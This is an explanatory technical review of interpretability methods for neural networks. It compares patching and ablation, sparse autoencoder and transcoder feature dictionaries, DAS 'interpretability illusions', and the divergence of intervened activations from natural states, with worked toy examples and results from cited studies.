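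Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since the remaining carrier keeps the score negative, but the same disagreement can occur with one carrier. If we replace carrier 2 with a constant −½, the base score is still −1, patching carrier 1 still raises it to ½, and ablating carrier 1 still raises it only to −½. A disagreement between patching and ablation therefore does not show that a network is redundant.

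Yavuz's first study is the reverse case. A neuron with an activation of about 2.5 on every question has a high level and almost no contrast, so it looks important under ablation but not under patching.

Khemais also found that patching and ablation disagreed in a small transformer trained to look up values in two formats. Patching the first layer's MLP moved the output by a median of 1.043 times the full difference between the two inputs and changed the answer in 85% of cases. With the weights that feed the same site ablated, the model still answered 57% of inputs correctly. This shows that the two tests can disagree in a trained network, but it is weak evidence that redundancy is the cause, because the search had found only one site where patching was sufficient.

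The theorem assumes that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged, but in a transformer, removing an attention head's output changes what the MLP in the same layer receives. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablations of five small networks. The simple model predicted the ablated network's answers less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

### Circuit scores under different ablations

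The replacement value matters for whole circuits too, because researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The methods differed in the replacement value, whether they ablated components or connections, and whether they treated token positions separately.

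Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2. Their score is the share of the full model's preference for the right name that remains when only the circuit works normally. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using averages at specific token positions. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used values from single sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated every position outside the circuit's components. Ablating connections instead of components raised scores, with a median well over 100% when the test distinguished between token positions. That version most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, so their 87% depends partly on how they tested it.

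A network with a known algorithm shows why no single method is correct. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One attention head depends on the position of each token, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling puts the same information back and the connection seems unnecessary. The connection becomes essential under zeroing, which deletes the positions.

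An earlier study treated the circuit required under zero ablation as the true one when grading three search methods based on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the circuit required under resampling and had all three search for connections. Each method then recovered that circuit perfectly.

The connection carries a constant, as the neurons do in the capital questions. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. The same applies to IOI, where Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to study how the model selects between names, given that it will output one.

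### What random neurons can rule out

A random-neuron control applies the same intervention to a random group of the same size, usually from the same layers. If this has no effect, the selected group's effect does not come merely from disturbing that many neurons. None of Yavuz's random groups changed the preferred answer in any of the 32 combinations of model and two-step question.

This is an easy test for a group that the researcher selected for its large effect on the same prompt. New prompts are a harder test, but the group from the capital questions also passed that one and still showed no sign of carrying information about particular capitals. Finding this out required a content-matched control, which replaces the selected neurons' values with their own values from other questions of the same kind.

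Comparing a group with random neurons also cannot establish that the group is unique. A model has tens of thousands of neurons or more, so a random dozen will almost never contain another sufficient group, even if several exist. In Yavuz's second study, random groups always failed, although many of the selected groups contained two disjoint subsets that were each sufficient.

They also cannot show that a group is specific to a task. For example, in Li and Subramani's component circuits, even ablating only the components that appeared in one task's circuit and not in another's usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the first task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

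Goodfire's random control therefore shows that its 18 neurons matter for the *Lion King* riddle, but not what they contribute. The change to "Simba" is less informative than it looks, because Yavuz found that small models often answer such questions with the bridge even without an intervention. Anything that disrupts the second step could therefore produce the same mistake. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons, but a simple content-matched control would replace their activations with those from a similar riddle about another film. If the model still answered "Scar", the neurons would probably be supplying a signal common to such riddles, while if it answered "Simba", their activity would have to contain something specific to the *Lion King* riddle.

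## Feature dictionaries that split the same activations differently

Single neurons are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a model's activation vectors into learned features, and intervene on those features instead. But two SAEs can learn different features from the same activations, so the choice of SAE affects what an intervention changes.

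### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations,

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ sets negative values to zero or, in the TopK variant, keeps only the k largest values. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, usually of length one. These directions make up the dictionary. Training brings ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most features at zero. For example, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained an SAE with 98,304 features on GPT-2 small, of which about 44 were active at a time.

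Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. To switch feature i off, they subtract fᵢdᵢ from h and run the later layers. To turn it up, they add a multiple of dᵢ, which is a form of steering. Both edits leave unchanged the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Removing one feature from two dictionaries

Take the activation vector h = (1, 0.8). One dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and another contains A and C = (0.6, 0.8). Then

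h = 1 × A + 0.8 × B  
h = 0.4 × A + 1 × C.

Both dictionaries reconstruct h exactly with two active features, and A is the same direction in both. But removing feature A leaves (0, 0.8) with the first dictionary and (0.6, 0.8) with the second, because C supplies part of the first coordinate. If the later layers answer "yes" when the first coordinate is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, removing A changes the answer with the first dictionary but not with the second.

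*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this kind of sharing as a reason to prefer steering to ablation, since ablating one feature can leave others that carry the same information. In the example, adding 1 × A gives (2, 0.8) with either dictionary. But setting A's activation to 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate with the first dictionary and 1.6 with the second. The choice of dictionary affects an edit that depends on how much of the vector is attributed to A, but not one that depends only on A's direction.

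More data can rule out one of the dictionaries. The vector (0, 1) is B in the first dictionary, but writing it in the second would require −0.75 × A + 1.25 × C, and feature activations cannot be negative. Whether real activations vary enough to determine a dictionary is an empirical question.

### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Each SAE had about 32,000 features and was trained on the outputs of one MLP in Pythia-160M, in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are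 perpendicular.

Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia SAE appeared in no other SAE.

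Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the feature. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs for the same model had an average similarity of about 0.80 between seeds, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results because Song and colleagues compared only decoder directions, chose their training settings for consistency, and used smaller dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose found to overlap more.

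Song and colleagues also explain when a dictionary should be unique. Two TopK SAEs must learn the same directions if both reconstruct the data perfectly, different sparse combinations of features always produce different vectors, and the data contain enough combinations. The vector (0, 1) ruled out C in a similar way. Real SAEs only approximate these conditions, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that they hold. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while dictionaries from different seeds match each other barely better than chance.

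In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features changed from run to run but spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs learn different axes for the same region, much as A and B span the same plane as A and C. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features had an effective dimension about 60%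 that of the activation space, so knowing their subspace does not narrow the possibilities much.

### Larger dictionaries

The size of the dictionary also changes its features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. A blue square then activates one feature instead of two, so training for sparsity favours the larger set.

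With the small dictionary, we can switch off "blue" and leave "square" in place, but with the large one, switching off "blue square" also removes the shape. We therefore can't use a single ablation in the large dictionary to test what would have happened if the square had not been blue.

To compare real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Reconstruction improved when the new feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and got worse when it duplicated information already there. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Some of the others resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that they were combinations like "blue square".

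Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the parts may well not capture everything in the Einstein feature. But the feature clearly has parts, and they conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features.

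### Ablating matched features

Differences between dictionaries would matter less if their matching features had the same effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that turn images into vectors. Li ablated a feature from one sparse autoencoder (SAE), separately ablated its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

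In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed, so the features had far more in common than chance would produce. But similar directions did not guarantee a pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2 with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed.

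Li measures the difference between the two edits, before the later layers run, as

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures whether the features are active in the same places, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. For feature A in the two-dimensional example, c and ρ are both 1 and r is 0.4, so the result is 0.36. This exceeds Li's limit of 0.25 even though the directions are identical.

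In each setting, applying the same limit to this formula correctly predicted at least 98.7% of the time whether a pair would pass. Exceptions occur because the later layers can magnify a small difference. One pair differed by 0.18 at the edited layer but by 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

Li tried to reproduce the ablation with a weighted sum of everything the second SAE's features contributed, which might be expected to work if seeds only changed the axes within a shared subspace. In the setting with the most passes, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560 pairs, probably because a feature consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active, and a fixed mixture of other features cannot easily reproduce the rule. The shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 may therefore not be enough to translate an ablation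 from one dictionary to another.

### Probe readouts and behavioural drivers

Even within one dictionary, the features that best reveal a variable may not be the ones that affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. A linear probe could still distinguish true statements from false ones from the model's activations.

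Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used the similarity between each feature's direction and the probe's weights. The other used gradients, which measure how much a small change in the feature's activation would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then ablated several sets of 16 features:

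| Ablated features | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most similar to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most similar to the probe's weights shifted the probe's reading over three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings, so inactivity does not explain why they changed fewer answers.

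The probe was still a useful guide to behaviour. The most effective set of features came from the probe's reading, using an optimiser that considered how active each feature was as well as its direction. The contrast between the other sets was also weaker on statements not used in the rankings, where ablating features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking.

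The features that changed answers did not control whether the model lied. In a test with 800 statements, ablating them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If the features had controlled lying, accuracy should have risen.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason why readouts and drivers can differ. Researchers often select features whose activations correlate with a behaviour on ordinary prompts. But from those prompts they can learn only how the output responds to the variation the prompts contain, and an intervention may move the activations in a direction outside that variation. The same problem arose in the XOR network, where two functions agreed on every ordinary input but gave different outputs under intervention.

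For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a statistical measure of association barely changed this, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit was only a quarter as large. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe probably did worse than chance partly because it used only the final token, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens.

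Gradients may have worked better here than in Tiwari and colleagues' ranking because Guo, Li and Chen multiplied them by the size and direction of the actual edit. Ablating a feature that is almost inactive does very little, even if its gradient is large.

### One feature or one per layer

SAEs describe the activations at one place in a network, so they do not show how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Researchers study this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the original model's MLPs. An attribution graph shows which of the replacement model's features were active on a prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, introduces this method with an 18-layer language model.

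In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, it can also contribute directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes the predicted output of layer ℓ as a sum over that layer and all earlier ones, which we can write, leaving out constants, as

ŷ_ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) a₁ + W^(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ,

where a_k contains the feature activations in layer k. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term. It therefore tends to learn a persistent feature again at each layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, and the graph shows several nodes where a cross-layer transcoder could use one.

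The single node is easier to read, but it can misrepresent the computation. Suppose the first MLP reads an input bit x and writes u = x, the second reads u and writes v = u, and the output is v. A per-layer transcoder needs two features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that is active when x = 1 and adds 1 to both u and v. The two replacement models give the same output for every input, and training for sparsity favours the cross-layer one because it has fewer active features.

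The per-layer and cross-layer replacements give different outputs under intervention. If x = 1 and we set u to 0 after the first layer, v becomes 0 in the original model and in the per-layer replacement. In the cross-layer replacement, v stays at 1 because the feature supplies it directly from x.

Ablating the cross-layer feature in the original model causes another problem. If we subtract its contribution to u, the second MLP already outputs 0. If we also subtract its contribution to v, the result is −1, because we have removed the same effect twice. Researchers who test such a graph therefore have to decide which layers to edit and whether to let the layers in between respond to the edit.

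*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean network with a known algorithm. The transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in language models.

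We cannot choose between them by checking which one imitates the model better. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of a vision model. An exact match on one prompt is even less informative. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, Anthropic's graphs include error nodes that supply whatever the transcoders miss, so the replacement model always reproduces the original on that prompt. The replacement model also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so we cannot use the graph to explain why a head attended to a particular token or to predict how an intervention would change where the head attends.

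Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a transcoder can use a different mechanism from the layer it imitates, even when it is trained to match that layer's output. The note gives the example of a one-layer network that computes absolute values with two neurons, one for positive numbers and one for negative. A transcoder could add a feature for a number that occurs often in the training data. That feature would give the right output for the number but correspond to nothing in the network.

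A crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on several layers at once, is not guaranteed to learn one feature for each variable that persists across those layers. *fmxcoders* found that only one or two layers effectively determined a typical crosscoder feature's activation.

### Useful features that are not canonical

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that best suits the task. A single feature for blue squares would be convenient for detecting them, while separate features for colour and shape would be better for changing one without the other. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

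This argument is a good defence of interventions with measured effects. Intervening on the 16 features that were high in both of Tiwari and colleagues' rankings changed about 12% of the model's answers, and that remains true even if another SAE would divide the activations differently. The argument is a weaker defence of conclusions drawn from an ablation that had no effect, because other features may carry the same information.

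An intervention that works with one SAE may not work with a new one. In Li's experiments, 30% to 88% of ablations failed to carry over when only the seed changed. One remedy is to use features that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and built new SAEs from them that reconstructed activations nearly as well as the originals. However, Song and colleagues warn that even a highly consistent dictionary can give unfaithful explanations, so recurrent features still need testing in the model.

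## A patched direction that works through an inactive pathway

DAS, unlike an SAE, chooses directions by their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the network itself may still not use a direction DAS finds, because a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run. They call this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that it is not an illusion, and much of the disagreement comes from different views of what an explanation is for.

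### Three units and one input

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  
y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing the second unit would change the output, but that unit is 0 on every input. The third unit carries x to the output.

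If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. We can instead swap the component along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), whose component along this direction is 2.83. The swap therefore adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0) to the base state, and the output is again 5.

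| Patched | Resulting hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction changes the output without changing the third unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, which makes the swap large, and the second unit passes the change on to the output. Patching either unit alone has no effect.

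### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the IOI task. In GPT-2's circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name mover heads in later layers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes very little.

This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to a 768-dimensional update to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore cannot affect anything later. We can split any direction into an unread part, which lies in those dimensions, and a read part, which affects the MLP's output.

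They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one among the MLP's neurons and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in this order, and measured the percentage fall in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated name. A fall of 100% means the model no longer favours either name, and a negative value means the patch increased the difference.

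| Patched | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The later layers together read every dimension of the residual stream, so the read part there means the part that the three main name mover heads use. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when reduced to its read part, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect.

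They recommend several tests for a direction found in this way, and the MLP direction failed all of them:

- Patch the whole component. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer.
- Patch only the read part. This removed about 70% of the effect.
- Check which part varies with the feature. The unread part distinguished the two name orders much better than the read part.
- Compare what the component writes before and after the patch. The MLP's output normally depended only weakly on the order of the names, but after the patch it depended on it strongly, and in the opposite direction.
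- Repeat the search with random weights in the component. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

In the last test, Makelov and colleagues left the real MLP in place and added to its output the change that the patch caused in a random MLP. This worked, which suggests that the direction exists because of where the MLP is in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned. The residual stream carries the order of the names into the MLP, so some direction among its neurons will vary with that order. The output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some direction among the neurons will write to the one that the name movers read. Combining these two neuron directions gives one that works. They therefore expect to find such a direction in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

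### Patches and weight edits

The same mechanism could help to explain why ROME can insert a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Patching an MLP along a direction v changes its output by cWv, where W is the output matrix and c is how far the source and base differ along v. We can get the same change by editing the weights to

W + (cWv)bᵀ, where bᵀk = 1,

and k is the MLP's activity at the subject token. When the MLP receives k, the added term contributes exactly cWv. If a patch can use an inactive pathway, a weight edit can therefore make that pathway permanently active.

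Makelov and colleagues also showed that interventions along a single direction closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. These interventions had almost no effect without the unread part of the direction. This supports the explanation suggested by the Space Needle example, in which an edit worked at a layer that normally contributes nothing.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but argue that sound explanations can fail the same tests. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the first part alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full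 change, so by this standard the third unit is an illusion too.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. The formula for a subspace swap uses directions of length one, and if we rescale the read part to that length, the output moves all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy.

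However, the test still fails after this correction. The small network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden state, so after rescaling, the third unit and the mixed direction have the same read part, and both pass. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit, even though the third unit is the one that carries the value to the output. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the read part can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

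Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a network's activity varies in whatever directions its earlier layers produce, and that nothing forces these directions to avoid dimensions that later layers ignore. We should therefore expect a faithful direction to have a component in those ignored dimensions, so having one is not a defect.

Their argument about the choice of basis is harder to answer. The small network's hidden state is a point in three-dimensional space, and we can describe it with rotated axes:

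| Axis | Value on input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71x | 1.41 |
| (−0.41, 0.41, −0.82) | −1.22x | 0 |
| (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0 | 1.73 |

The mixed direction is now the axis that carries x to the output. The second axis varies without affecting the output, and the third can affect the output but stays constant. The original third unit is a combination of these two axes, so it is the "illusion" in this description. Makelov and colleagues give this rotation in their appendix and concede that the labels in the small network are artificial.

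Wu and colleagues compare the network to the calculation x − x + x, in which two copies of the input cancel and a third remains. Swapping along the mixed direction replaces only the first copy, so if the input is 1 and the swapped-in value is 5, the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Describing the network this way is just as accurate as saying that the first two units contribute nothing.

### Training and evaluation

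Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments found illusions in real models. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. In earlier work, they got an interchange intervention accuracy of about 85% on a different task with a larger model. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the model's behaviour barely changes. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

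That example describes a model with almost no preference to begin with. GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, so it favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also note that four heads write the information about name order and three heads are the main ones to read it, so patching one component alone would rarely change the answer. Even so, a researcher who judged the MLP direction by its IIA would have rejected it, so the experiment is a better warning about partial effects than about high IIA.

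Extending the search to 100 dimensions produced a 62% fall and changed 13% of answers. When Makelov and colleagues split those dimensions into read and unread parts and patched both, the fall shrank to 17% and only 2% of answers changed. The effect therefore does not depend on a single direction, but it was still too small to change most answers.

The criticism of the training method applies mainly to a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS could succeed by finding any direction that always produces the source's answer, even if that direction represents nothing general about facts. The criticism does not apply to the IOI experiment, which tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

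### Two aims for an explanation

The two groups agree about much of the evidence. Both expect such directions to be common in MLPs. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and also found that a single direction after layer 8 captured the order of the names well in the residual stream (IIA of about 70%) but poorly in the MLP (4%). Both groups accept that several high-level descriptions can fit the same network. Makelov and colleagues still recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking the results by other means.

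They disagree about what makes an explanation good. Makelov and colleagues want to know how the model reaches its answer in an ordinary run, and they treat attention heads and MLPs as meaningful parts of that process. They acknowledge that an MLP could contain two signals that cancel, since GPT-2 has heads that work against each other. But they think nearly perfect cancellation is unlikely to occur in every MLP between two communicating components.

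Wu and colleagues think an explanation should predict what the network does under a specified set of interventions. A direction meets this standard if swaps along it reliably have the predicted effect, even if the network never uses that direction in an ordinary run. They would regard a well-supported case of this as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure.

The argument about bases shows that whether a direction is inactive depends on how we divide the network into parts. This is decisive for the small network, where nothing favours one set of axes. In GPT-2, we can avoid the problem by considering the MLP as a whole, because its total output hardly depends on the order of the names, however we divide its neurons' activity. A swap along the learned direction does weaken the right answer, but this doesn't show that the MLP normally sends the name movers information about which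 name came first.

### States that no input produces

The patched state (3, 2, 1) could never occur in an ordinary run of the small network, because the second unit is always 0 in such a run. The state (1, 0, 5), which results from patching the third unit, could never occur either, because the first and third units are always equal. Any objection to unnatural states therefore applies to both patches.

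Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this problem is almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

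More generally, patching coordinates always produces a natural state only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is itself natural. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state with the right first coordinate, patching in the second coordinate from another natural state, and so on. If no patch ever leaves the natural set, the final combination must belong to it. A convex set, meaning one with no dents or holes, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Whenever two coordinates are correlated, some patch will break the correlation.

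Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence in Llama-based language models, using three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping directions with a version of DAS. With each method, the modified states differed more from natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

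### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence can be harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. For example, (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the first unit, which has no effect on the output. Divergence is also harmless when later layers depend only on whether a value is positive or negative. Replacing 3 with 0.5 may then create an unnatural combination, but it has no further effect.

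Harmful divergence activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that output 0 unless their input is positive. It answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. There are two natural states for each answer. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
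|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, with the difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, with the difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but in the first case it works through unit 3, which no natural state activates. Intervening this way can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also contributes to a third answer, C. A context signal of 0.8 then makes the modified network answer C, although no natural state produces that answer at that signal level.

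Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what we claim. In the small network, (3, 2, 1) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4). This difference does not change the output, because 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. The divergence is therefore harmless if we claim only that the output layer received the equivalent of an input of 5, but harmful if we claim that the signal passed through the third unit. Grant and colleagues make the same distinction between a claim about a whole computation and one about its individual steps.

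To reduce divergence, they added a penalty to DAS training that pulls each modified state towards the average of natural states in which the variables have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty helped the learned directions work on classes left out of training. But an intervention with less divergence can still switch on an inactive pathway, and they had no general way to identify the harmful cases.

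### Detecting planted pathways

It is difficult to test a detector for harmful divergence, because nobody knows which interventions in a real model work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit has the activation

a = max(0, uᵀx − b),

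where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is higher than uᵀx on any prompt in the test set. The units are therefore silent on all these prompts, but an intervention can activate them. If an intervention gives the intended answer, and the answer changes when the researchers switch the added pathways off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

The models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" followed by "are" or "is") or a pronoun that matches a noun such as "king". Three of the four types of added pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range or used new units that were normally inactive. The fourth spread its effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

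Liu and Chen tested several detectors on interventions that had produced the intended answer. They scored each detector by how often it rated a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks:

| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways visible only in combinations |
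|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural state at the patched site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restrict later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| First move later activity towards nearby natural states, then restrict it | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

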